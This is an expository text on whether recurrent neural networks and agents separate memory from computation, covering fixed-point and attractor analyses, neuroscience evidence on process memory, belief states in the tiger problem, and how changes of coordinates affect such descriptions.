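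This method clarifies the two-number network in which a "memory" part and a "computation" part each altered the other. The network's matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.4. The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the direction $(1, 1)$, so every state with $m = c$ is a fixed point. These fixed points form a continuous line, called a line attractor, which can hold a graded quantity. The eigenvalue of 0.4 belongs to the direction $(1, -5)$, along which deviations fade with a time constant of 1.1 steps. The network therefore divides cleanly into a direction along which the state persists and one along which it settles, even though it does not divide cleanly into $m$ and $c$.

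However, a unit with a short time constant can still have a long memory. At the two stable points of the tanh unit, the derivative is about 0.17, which gives a time constant of roughly half a step, yet the unit holds its bit forever. The eigenvalue measures how quickly the unit returns to its fixed point after a deviation, while the bit is stored in which of the two points the unit occupies. An analyst should therefore look for slow directions when the memory is a graded quantity, and for several stable points when it is a choice among a few items.

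### Eight memories and the routes between them

Sussillo and Barak tested their method on small artificial tasks, and a three-bit memory became the standard example. The network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times on three input channels. Each of its three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels, so there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations to remember.

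Starting from 600 recorded states of a trained network with 1,000 units, Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the network used the saddles, they varied the size of a pulse that normally flips one bit. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the new memory instead of returning to the old one. This fits the view well, since the state stays still while the network stores a memory and moves along definite routes when the memory is updated.

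In another of their tasks, the network had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. Each frequency had a fixed point with two unstable directions, in the middle of the path that the state traced. The eigenvalues at this point predicted the frequency of the wave, so the point helped to explain the state's movement, but it stored nothing because the state circled it without resting there.

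In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether such results depend on the design of the network. For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, including LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs. For the three-bit task, they turned each network's fixed points into a graph by nudging the state off each point 100 times and recording where it ended up. The graphs were very similar across designs, with eight stable points and saddles leading to them.

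The shape of the activity, by contrast, differed systematically between designs. By a standard measure of similarity, some trained networks were even closer to untrained ones than to trained networks with a different nonlinearity. The pattern of fixed points therefore seems a better guide to how a network does its task. But the comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded any that didn't have the most common number. Fewer than 10% were discarded, but leaving them out makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it was.

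### Line attractors that compute while they store

A line attractor like the one in the two-number example also appears in networks trained on ordinary text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read a review one word at a time and judge whether it is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points close to a single curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

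The linear approximation shows how a word can influence a verdict much later. If a word with input vector $x$ comes $k$ steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{in}}\, x\big).$$

$J_{\text{in}}$ contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the input. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ of $J$ measures how much of the word enters direction $a$, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the network keeps it. The time constant was around 1,000 words for the slowest direction and around 100 for the next two. The average review had about 175 words, so a compliment at the start still affected the network's state at the end.

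The state's position on the line is a running total of the evidence. Storage keeps this total and computation adds to it, but both depend on the same direction and the same eigenvalue close to 1. If that eigenvalue were 0.5, the network could neither hold its total nor accumulate one. The same dynamics operate during neutral words and telling ones, and only the input differs. A defender of the dynamic view could still say that the network stores during neutral words and computes during telling ones, which is a useful distinction between moments but does not establish two kinds of dynamics.

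This account explains most, but not all, of the network's behaviour. A simple model that ignores word order classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. The researchers suspect the difference comes from phrases such as "not bad", for which they found no mechanism. The linear approximation was also about 10% off at each step, and these errors built up over a whole review until its predictions were much worse than the network's.

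The number of slow directions is also an unreliable count of the things stored. In one task from their survey of network designs, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had networks add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The simplest networks did this with a single eigenvalue near 1. Gated networks, whose gates can carry a unit's old value forward almost unchanged, had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the same running total over more directions.

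### Motifs shared across tasks

The state of a network trained on one task might stay still or move in ways specific to that task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) therefore trained single networks on 15 tasks, with an extra input indicating which task to do. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits, and responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

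During the wait, the state settled on a ring of approximate fixed points, with a position on the ring for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues established that the two tasks used the same ring by gradually changing the task input from one task's value to the other's and following the fixed points as they moved. An unbroken path counts as evidence of sharing, but a broken one doesn't rule it out, because a different route between the two inputs might have been unbroken. They call a reusable pattern of dynamics like this ring a dynamical motif. Other motifs included a boundary between two categories and a pair of stable points for remembering a category.

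They then lesioned the networks by setting the output of a cluster of units to zero throughout a trial. One cluster was most active during delayed responses, and silencing it impaired only the tasks that required them. The fixed points during the stimulus barely changed, but during the response the ring no longer rotated into the directions that the output layer reads. Another cluster handled stimuli that called for a response in the opposite direction. Silencing it had little effect on the fixed points of tasks that called for a response in the same direction as the stimulus.

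That second lesion is half of a double dissociation, because it damages a transformation and spares the memory of a direction. The other half would be a lesion to the memory ring that leaves the reversal intact in a task without a delay. When Driscoll and colleagues lesioned the ring, the spared task they analysed in detail was a categorisation task, which relies on a memory of its own, so that result separates two memories from each other. The clusters lined up with individual units only in networks whose units could not have negative activity. Networks with tanh units had a similar organisation, but it was spread across units, so silencing whole units would not isolate it.

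A learning experiment also supports this view. The researchers trained a network on one task that involved reversing a direction and another that involved remembering one. They then froze everything except the input vector for a new task that required both. The network learned the new task about as well as one trained on all 14 other tasks, while networks that had never learned to reverse a direction learned it slowly. So the network could combine memory and reversal like components. But the motifs don't divide neatly into storage and computation, because the same ring holds a direction during the wait and produces the response once it has turned towards the output.

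### Attractors in navigating agents

Unlike the tasks so far, the one in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020) gives the network an environment to act in. An agent moves on a 15-by-15 grid and sees only the eight squares around it. It must reach a reward in one of two places, and in most versions of the task a signal indicates which. Since most squares look identical, the agent has to work out its position from its own moves and the walls it has touched.

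The recurrent weights were trained in advance on random walks, with the correct answers provided. Some networks learned mainly to report their position and others to report the last wall they had touched, while a third group kept its random weights. Reinforcement learning then trained only the readout that assigns a value to each move. The attractors therefore came from the earlier training, and rewards did not shape them.

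Xu and Barak looked for slow points by recording states while the agent moved and letting the dynamics relax from each one. Networks trained on walls had four separate fixed points, one for each wall. Networks trained on position had a smooth sheet of slow points on which neighbouring squares were close together, though it was closer to four sheets because the last wall also affected the state. Agents with the sheet coped better with new obstacles, and agents with the four points coped better when the arena was stretched.

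The sheet both stores and computes, like the line attractor in the sentiment networks. It keeps the agent's position when nothing changes, and each move shifts the state along it, so the agent adds up its steps on the same sheet that stores their sum. The researchers found no slow points in the random networks, which relied on a brief, fading trace of the last wall. Some of these networks still navigated reasonably well with suitable settings, so an agent can evidently navigate without the slow points that the dynamic view associates with storage.

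### Memory without a fixed point for each item

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns separated by a delay. At the end of the delay, they let each network keep running without input. In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point for the remembered pattern. In 534, it drifted to the same fixed point whatever the pattern had been. Another 182 went into a repeating cycle, and 105 ended at a fixed point or in a cycle depending on the pattern. So 54% of the networks did the task without resting at a fixed point for each pattern.

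The 534 drifting networks stored their memory on a slow manifold, a surface along which the state moves gradually while a weighted sum of its units stays roughly constant. Ghazizadeh and Ching encouraged such a constant sum during training, so the proportions of each network type they found may not hold for networks trained in other ways. The drifting networks' performance declined once delays exceeded twice the usual length, while networks with a fixed point per item were unaffected by delays several times longer than usual. But the drifting networks withstood noise in the first pattern far better. In the others, noise could push the state towards the wrong fixed point, and the network would then hold the wrong memory indefinitely.

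Eigenvalues can be badly misleading about memory. An extreme example is a network of six units in a row, where each unit takes on the value of the one before it at every step. In the maze task, a cue of +1 or −1 enters the first unit at step 0 and reaches the sixth at step 5, just as the maze appears. All the network's eigenvalues are zero, its only fixed point has every unit at zero, and its activity changes at every step. Yet the six units sum to the cue from step 0 to step 5. The network therefore stores the cue perfectly for exactly as long as the task requires, but fixed-point analysis would find no memory in it.

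A defender can respond by asking whether the stored variable stays constant, rather than whether the state does. The view can then account for the drifting networks and the chain of units. But the analyst must now know which variable to look at, and the method had seemed attractive because it did not require this knowledge.

### Attractors that are only approximate

An apparent line or ring of fixed points is rarely exact. A continuous attractor requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the attractor is bounded and smooth, and the state returns to it quickly from outside, a sufficiently small change to the dynamics leaves behind a slow manifold of the same shape. The state drifts at most points on this manifold. A ring, for example, may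 keep a few stable points with saddles between them, or it may have no fixed points, so that the state circulates slowly around it.

The speed of the drift limits how much the network can forget. If $v$ is the greatest speed on the manifold, the average distance of the state from where it began is at most $vt$ after time $t$. A network that has to remember for 256 steps can therefore do almost as well with a slow ring as with a perfect one. Sussillo and Barak had seen a similar arrangement in a network that output the average of the last two pulses it received. Its slow points formed a plane with only two true fixed points, and they had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to map the drift, while a normal trial took about 30 seconds.

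Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks of several designs to keep track of a heading or remember a place on a circle. Nearly all the arrangements they describe had a slow ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied widely. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could be equally accurate over the 256 steps used in training but differ in accuracy in longer tests, where the state slides to the nearest stable point. Networks with more stable points had smaller errors in the long run.

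This limits the earlier claim that the pattern of fixed points is universal. The three-bit task requires eight distinguishable memories, so eight stable points are a natural solution. A task with a continuous variable does not favour any particular number of fixed points, and the networks share the shape of the slow region instead. This also means that "persists" is a matter of degree in the dynamic view. A direction with a time constant of 100 steps stores the colour in the maze task, but would count as fading in a task that lasted 1,000 steps.

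### Fixed points that take part in computation

A fixed point can also be part of a computation. In the tanh unit, the unstable point at zero is the border between the two colours. A faint or noisy cue leaves the unit on one side of zero, and the unit then moves to the memory on that side, which amounts to making a decision. The unit also needs this point to store both memories, because a single unit of this kind always has an unstable point between two stable ones.

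The saddles in the three-bit network also have both roles. So does the unstable point that Driscoll and colleagues found in their categorisation tasks. It pushed the state away from the boundary between categories and towards one of the two stable points that stored the answer. The state also slows down near a saddle, so $q$ can be as low when a network has not yet settled on one of two answers as when it is storing a memory.

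In some networks, reaching a fixed point is the whole computation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network designs, describes implicit-state models, whose internal state is defined as the solution of $z^* = F(z^*, x)$, which the network computes from the input $x$. A recurrent agent could solve a maze similarly if the maze stayed in view, by letting estimates of the distance to the door spread from square to square until they stopped changing. The final state would be a fixed point containing a route that the agent had never observed.

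Conversely, an agent's state has to keep changing after it has finished planning. At a fixed point, the agent would make the same move over and over. If it is following a stored route of left, up, up, right during the blank steps 6 to 9, its state has to change so that the next move reaches the output. A late planner's state changes during those steps too, so a changing state alone doesn't distinguish an agent that is working out a route from one that is following a route it already has.

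### When the inputs never pause

All of these analyses hold the input constant, which is reasonable for tasks with clear pauses. In the three-bit task, the analyst sets the pulses to zero. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues receive inputs that change abruptly between phases and stay constant within each one, apart from noise. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) uses the same 15 tasks and attributes the interpretability of their fixed points to inputs of this kind. It supports the method for such tasks but does not extend it to an agent whose view changes at every step. Driscoll and colleagues caution that fixed points may not capture the dynamics well when inputs change continuously.

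For an acting agent, each observation selects a different update, with its own fixed points and its own $J$. The state may never come near any of these points before the next observation replaces them. Even in the maze task, the agent sees the maze for a single update, so a fixed point that it would reach after 50 updates of the same view has little to do with what it does. The eigenvalues for separate observations also don't combine in a simple way. Suppose that two observations give

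$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so if either observation stayed in view, every deviation would eventually fade with a time constant of 1.4 steps. If the two observations alternate, the largest eigenvalue of the product $J_1 J_2$ is about 4.5, and a deviation can grow by that factor every two steps. An analyst who examined each observation separately would conclude that the agent forgets almost at once, when small differences in its past have growing effects on its state.

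The alternative is to follow the path that the agent actually takes. Multiplying the derivatives along it,

$$\delta_T \approx J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \delta_t,$$

shows which small changes to the state at step $t$ survive to step $T$ under that sequence of observations. Sussillo and Barak tried a related approximation in their averaging network, replacing the full update at each moment with the linear one from the nearest slow point. It reproduced the storage of a new pulse closely (a mean squared error of 0.0067) and the shifting of the previous pulse into its new role less closely (0.074). They left a full treatment of time-varying inputs to future work.

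The product still treats the observations as given, like the replayed flights of Conrad and colleagues. If the environment responds to the agent's changed actions, the same memory can give the opposite impression. In Xu and Barak's agents trained on position, the state became a more accurate guide to position as the agent touched more walls. If an analyst disturbs such an agent's estimate of its position and the disturbance soon disappears, the agent may forget quickly, or it may remember its position well and have corrected the error when it touched the next wall.

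## The view that memory is part of processing

An agent that receives new input at every step may never have a moment when it only stores information. On the third view, this is normal, and trying to divide a recurrent state into a store and a processor reflects a mistaken idea of memory. Arguments for this view have come separately from neuroscience and the theory of optimal decisions.

### Process memory

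Hasson, Chen and Honey (2015), in *Hierarchical process memory*, trace the usual separation of memory from processing to digital computers, where a processor computes and separate hardware, such as RAM or a hard disk, holds the data. Early models of working memory similarly had small buffers that information enters and later leaves. Many researchers have since given up the physical separation and accept that the brain's visual areas hold visual memories, but they still treat holding a memory as a different function from handling new input.

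Hasson and colleagues also reject the separation of memory from processing. They define process memory as active traces of past information that a circuit uses to process incoming information. For example, a listener who hears "The boy took the ball and he kicked it into the goal" needs to remember "the ball" to understand "it". On their account, the neurons that interpret "it" already carry a trace of the earlier words, so the brain doesn't have to retrieve them from a buffer. They argue that virtually all circuits in the cortex work this way.

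### Scrambled stories and films

Their main evidence comes from experiments that measured how far back in time earlier input still affects each part of the brain. People in a scanner heard a story in its original order, with its paragraphs, sentences or words shuffled, or played backwards. For each version, the researchers correlated the activity of each brain area across listeners. An area that responds only to the current sound should respond similarly across listeners in every version. If an area depends on the context of a paragraph, its responses should be similar only when the paragraphs are intact.

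A brain area's temporal receptive window is how long earlier parts of a stimulus can affect the area's response to new parts. Early auditory areas responded consistently even to backward speech, which suggests windows of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Other areas had windows of several seconds, long enough for a sentence. A few, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, responded consistently only to the full story and to shuffled paragraphs, so their windows lasted tens of seconds or more. Experiments with silent films found a similar gradient in the visual system, and recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain during a film with sound also showed one.

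The windows also changed length with the speed of the speech. When the researchers slowed or sped up the speech, the brain's responses slowed or sped up with it, until the speech reached about double speed and became hard to understand. A trace that faded at a fixed rate per second would not adjust in this way.

These experiments show that information from the last paragraph reaches an area, but not that the area itself retains it, because a store elsewhere could supply it. Hasson and colleagues point out that areas with longer windows also have slower activity when there is no stimulus, as recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex suggest. This fits the idea that each area keeps its own traces, but it is a correlation, and nobody in these studies removed a possible outside store to see whether the windows shrank.

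### What delay tasks build in

Much of the evidence for separate stores comes from delay tasks, in which a subject sees an item, waits, and then uses it. During the wait, the subject must hold the item without processing it, and mixing it with new input would only cause errors. The task design therefore separates storage from processing before any neural activity is recorded. Hasson and colleagues accept that sustained activity during delays reveals how people hold information by paying attention to it, but write that such findings "do not necessarily provide evidence" for separate systems.

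The objection applies to the experiment in which macaques waited before looking at a sequence of places, to the three-bit memory network, whose inputs stay at zero between pulses, and to the recall variant of the maze task. But stories create the opposite bias. Each sentence depends on the ones before it, so an experimenter who uses stories will tend to find memory wherever there is processing. Some agents also face real delays, and the four blank steps in the maze task are part of the agent's world.

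### The belief state

The parallel argument for agents starts from what an ideal agent would carry from step to step. A belief state $b_t$ gives the probability of each possible state of the world, given all the observations and actions so far. When the agent takes action $a_{t-1}$ and then observes $o_t$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_t(s') = \frac{O(o_t \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o_t \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}.$$

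$T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The sum in the numerator predicts the world's current state, and the factor $O(o_t \mid s')$ corrects the prediction using the new observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that has $b_{t-1}$ can forget everything else about its past without losing any reward, if it knows $T$ and $O$. The update has the same form as a recurrent network's.

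*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) discusses decisions of this kind and is the usual reference for the tiger problem, a small example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives an imperfect clue to where the tiger is.

Suppose that listening is right 85% of the time, and let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.50. The tiger doesn't move, so the prediction step changes nothing. After a sound from the left,

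$$b = \frac{0.85 \times 0.50}{0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.50} = 0.85,$$

and after a second sound from the left,

$$b = \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97.$$

The number 0.97 is a record of the past, since the agent could not have reached it without hearing the two sounds. It is also the result of an inference, since neither sound was 97% reliable. The agent keeps no separate copy of the sounds. If the next sound comes from the right, $b$ returns to exactly 0.85, and the state no longer shows whether the agent has heard one sound or three.

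If the tiger can move, an agent must update its belief even when it hears nothing new. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the task in which the tiger changes sides with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Without a new sound, a belief of 0.97 should fall to 0.88, then 0.80, then 0.74, because old evidence becomes less relevant. An agent that stored 0.97 unchanged would be overconfident. In the maze task, the colour of the cue never changes, so the agent should keep the same belief about it when the view is blank. A defender of this view can therefore treat pure storage as a special case of belief updating, in which the world does not change and no new information arrives.

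However, an agent can act on the right belief without carrying it. It could keep only $n$, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, and work out

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + (0.15/0.85)^n}$$

whenever it has to act. It could also keep the raw sequence of sounds. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a design close to the first option. RWKV is a recurrent architecture, and this version keeps running sums of its inputs and of transformed inputs, from which a fixed function computes an estimate and its uncertainty. The theory of belief states requires an optimal agent's state to contain enough information to act as well as the belief would allow. How much of the inference the agent has already done, and how much it leaves to the readout, is a further question.

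### Belief-like content in trained networks

The first results on trained networks came before 2025. Lambrechts measured how much information the recurrent states of value-learning agents carried about the belief. In one task, a clue at the start shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a 50-step corridor. The agent only has to remember this one-bit clue to act well. A belief that also includes the agent's position in the corridor contains up to 6.7 bits. The best agents' states carried an estimated 6.5 bits, and no agent with fewer than 5 reached the maximum reward. Agents that estimate the value of actions may need more than the clue, because a distant treasure is worth less than a near one.

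In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs with 50 units to predict reward in tasks modelled on experiments with mice. An odour signals a reward that arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one task the reward fails to come 10% of the time. In that task, a wait without reward can be evidence that none is coming, and the probability of this rises from 10% to 18% by the time half of the rewards would have arrived.

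The networks learned only by predicting reward and never received the correct beliefs. In the task with missing rewards, a linear readout of their state still explained 67% of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 41% for untrained networks. The state also changed as a belief should when no input arrived, drifting back to its resting point soon after the last moment a reward could arrive. Networks trained on a task without missing rewards took longer to return.

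But networks with only two units predicted reward about as well, and their states were much less belief-like. An agent that needs only one number, the expected reward, does not need the full belief that an ideal observer would use to compute it. The networks also chose no actions, so their states were not used to prepare decisions.

Kuo and colleagues applied a stricter test to agents that act. They trained one model to map the agent's state to the correct belief and another to map the belief back to the agent's state. Decoding tests only the first mapping. In a task that required choosing between two uncertain sources of reward, even an untrained network's recurrent layer passed that part of the test. It kept a more detailed record of the past than the belief requires, and a powerful enough decoder could compute the belief from that record on its own.

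The recurrent layers of trained agents failed the test in the other direction, from belief to network state, including in tasks where the agents earned close to the best possible reward. The tiger problem shows how this can happen. The sounds "left" and "left, right, left" give the same belief, 0.85, but they may leave a network in different states, in which case no mapping from 0.85 can recover both. What the states contain beyond the belief could be leftover detail about the past or part of a calculation about what to do, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

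What a network learns to predict seems to affect how well it represents beliefs. Kuo and colleagues also trained agents in which a recurrent encoder learned to predict the next observation and reward, and passed a small summary to a separate network that chose actions. These summaries matched the correct beliefs more closely in both directions than a layer of the same size in agents trained on reward alone. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that networks trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence, including LSTMs, represent beliefs linearly, and that the linear representations in randomly initialised networks are much less accurate. Predicting the whole future of a sequence requires more of the belief than predicting one reward.

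These probes cannot always distinguish a belief about the hidden state from a prediction of the next observation. In the tiger problem, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is $0.15 + 0.7b$, which is a linear function of the belief $b$, so a linear probe that finds one also finds the other. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes a process with the same property among the 40 it uses. Across all 40, probes recovered more about beliefs than next-symbol predictions alone would explain, by about as much as theory predicted. However, the study used off-the-shelf language models, so this result is only weak evidence about recurrent agents.

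### Shared circuits and separable functions

Suppose that a trained agent did keep exactly one number in the tiger problem. It would still be possible to damage its memory without damaging its ability to interpret sounds. Let $\ell = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, the logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left. For a tiger that stays put, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\ell_t = \lambda\, \ell_{t-1} + g\, e_t, \qquad \lambda = g = 1,$$

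where $e_t$ is $+1.73$ for a sound from the left and $-1.73$ for one from the right. This is a running total, like the one on the line attractor in the sentiment networks.

If an analyst sets $g$ to zero after two sounds from the left, the agent's confidence stays at 0.97 whatever it hears next. If the analyst instead sets $\lambda$ to zero, the agent interprets each sound correctly but forgets it at the next one, so its confidence never exceeds 0.85. This double dissociation comes from changing the update, so it shows that memory and processing are separable in the weights. They are not separable in the state, because the record and the conclusion are the same number, $\ell$, and erasing it removes both.

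The claim that the same neurons store and process information therefore counts against a separate place for memory, but it leaves open whether retention and interpretation can fail independently. Hasson and colleagues keep some divisions of function themselves. In their framework, frontal and parietal networks protect memories from new input, and the hippocampus and its neighbours bind and consolidate them. They note that people with hippocampal amnesia can follow a conversation or summarise a short passage even though they struggle to form lasting memories of events. This separates lasting memory of events from the memory that survives, which Hasson and colleagues regard as part of processing.

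### What a belief leaves out

A belief describes the world but does not specify how to act in it. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes the standard agent as first updating its belief by Bayes' rule and then using that belief to select an action.

The second step can be much harder than the first. In the tiger problem, let the treasure be worth 10 points, the tiger cost 100 and each listen cost 1, and let the game end when a door opens. If the tiger is on the left with probability $b$, opening the right door is worth on average

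$$10b - 100(1 - b) = 110b - 100,$$

which is $-6.5$ at $b = 0.85$ and about 6.7 at $b = 0.97$. An agent that has to finish now should open the door at 0.97. But if the agent can listen as often as it likes, it should listen again. With a probability of 0.83, a third sound will agree with the first two, raising $b$ to 0.995 and the value of opening to 9.4. Otherwise $b$ falls back to 0.85 and the agent keeps listening. Allowing for both outcomes and the cost of listening, this plan is worth about 7.8 points. The belief is 0.97 in both cases, and the best action differs because the agent has different options later on.

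For $K$ possible states of the world, a belief update takes at most about $K^2$ multiplications. Finding the best action for every belief is much harder. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving this problem exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which means no known method stays practical for all problems as they grow. When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

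The agents with separate encoders show that a designer can put inference and choice in different networks. Letting the reward signal train the encoder as well did not consistently improve the beliefs. This design does not separate memory from inference, however, because the encoder does both.

An agent's choices can also fail to follow its beliefs. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents write their belief as a line of text to carry it from one turn to the next, and, as the title indicates, their answers can contradict it. In one of Kuo and colleagues' tasks, ten options pay out and an eleventh reveals which of them pays best. Agents trained on reward alone learned to choose the eleventh option first but did not consistently use the information it revealed. Their internal states were also hard to interpret as beliefs, so the fault may lie in how they represented the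 information as well as in how they acted on it.

A trained agent might not plan while it acts. Training can build a rule such as "open the right door once $b$ exceeds 0.99" into its weights, so that choosing an action takes a single comparison. In that case, the hard computation took place during training, and the recurrent state never contained it.

The maze task leaves more room for planning during an episode. Once the agent has seen the maze at step 5, an ideal belief gives the colour of the cue, the walls and the agent's square with certainty. The best route follows from these facts, but an agent that plans early also carries the route's moves, which the belief does not list.

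## The view that the distinction depends on the description

On the fourth view, a network has only a state and an update, and "memory" and "computation" are terms in an analyst's description of it. Two analysts could therefore divide the same network differently without either making a mistake. The other three views treat storing and computing as things the network itself does, and differ on how the two are related.

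### All memory, all computation

Consider a single unit with the update $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + o_t$. Writing out its history gives

$$h_t = o_t + 0.5\,o_{t-1} + 0.25\,o_{t-2} + \dots + 0.5^t\,h_0.$$

After ten steps, less than 0.1% of the starting value $h_0$ remains, so the unit's value depends almost entirely on past inputs. The same is true of every number in the state of any system whose starting state fades. This property is called fading memory, and it is also the condition of a theorem about how much such systems can compute. Some units hold a value indefinitely, like the tanh unit that stores the colour of the cue. But an agent usually starts every episode from the same state, so any difference between its states in two episodes must still come from its inputs. A sceptic can therefore call the whole state memory.

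The sceptic can also call everything the network does computation, because every step applies the map $F$. Even a unit that holds its value applies a map, $h_t = h_{t-1}$.

This argument depends on very broad definitions. If memory means any dependence on past inputs, and computation means applying any map, then both words describe every recurrent network as a whole and can't distinguish its parts. A narrower claim, such as "the state at step 3 carries the colour of the cue", is true of some agents and false of others. To defend the fourth view, sceptics have to show that narrower claims are arbitrary too, and they usually do this by changing the coordinates.

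### Changing the coordinates

Let $g$ be any invertible function on states, and let $k = g(h)$ be the state in new coordinates. The network becomes

$$k_t = g\big(F(g^{-1}(k_{t-1}),\, o_t)\big), \qquad y_t = R\big(g^{-1}(k_t)\big).$$

A recurrent network can be rewritten so that it gives the same output for every sequence of observations, and therefore earns the same reward. No behavioural test can favour one version over the other, but the two can divide into parts very differently.

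Take the perfectly separated two-number network, with $m_t = m_{t-1}$ and $c_t = 0.5\,c_{t-1}$. Keep $m$ and replace $c$ with $c' = c + m^2$. The update for $c'$ is

$$c'_t = 0.5\,c'_{t-1} + 0.5\,m_{t-1}^2.$$

$m$ affects $c'$ at every step, although it never affected $c$. Ablating $c'$ is also a different experiment from ablating $c$, because setting $c'$ to zero sets $c$ to $-m^2$. The fixed points, which lay on the line $c = 0$, now lie on the parabola $c' = m^2$.

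Some properties survive. If $F$ leaves $h^*$ unchanged, the new update leaves $g(h^*)$ unchanged, so fixed points stay fixed points. If $G$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $h^*$, the linear approximation $J$ becomes $G J G^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. In the example, the new matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ m & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, as before. More generally:

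| Property | Any smooth $g$ with a smooth inverse | Invertible linear $g$ | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points and repeating cycles | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Which fixed point each state leads to | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Linear subspaces | Can bend | Survive | Survive |
| What a linear probe can read | Can change | Survives | Survives |
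| Right angles between subspaces | Can change | Can change | Survive |
| Distance travelled in one update | Can change | Can change | Survives |

The argument therefore weakens the idea of separate places more than the idea of separate dynamics. For example, the perpendicular planes in the macaque recordings are perpendicular only if each axis is the activity of one recorded neuron.

The dynamic view also depends partly on the description, because it relies on slow points. If a point moves a distance of exactly zero per update, that distance is zero in any coordinates, but a small distance can become larger. This affects most of the apparent line and ring attractors in trained networks, because they are only approximate. The effect is limited if $g$ is not extreme. For example, if $g$ stretches no distance more than tenfold, it can make a slow point look at most ten times faster.

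Someone who holds that memory and computation occupy separate places in the state can answer that a network's units are its natural coordinates. In a simple recurrent network, tanh acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or flipping their signs gives another network of the same form, but most other changes of coordinates $g$ do not. This is a good reason to treat units as special, but it may not help locate memory and computation in particular units, since trained networks often spread a variable over many of them.

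### A bit that turns

Suppose that an agent stores the colour of the cue as a vector in a plane, and that the update turns the vector by 90 degrees at every blank step:

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}.$$

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cue | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue cue | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

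A reader with a clock can always recover the colour by turning the vector back by the right amount, so for this reader the plane stores one bit perfectly. A reader without a clock who finds the vector at (0, 1) cannot tell whether the cue was red and one step has passed, or the cue was blue and three steps have passed. If all steps are equally likely, this reader sees only movement and can learn nothing about the colour from the vector. Even a very powerful probe trained on all steps together would do no better than guessing.

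A reader who already knows the colour can use the same vector to tell how many steps have passed, up to multiples of four. So whether the vector records the colour or counts the steps depends on the reader.

The result also depends on how often the analyst samples the state. The one-step update has a single fixed point, at the origin, and its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$, so the state rotates without fading. The four-step update returns every state to where it started, so its eigenvalues are both 1 and every state is a fixed point. An analyst who samples only every fourth step would therefore find ideal storage.

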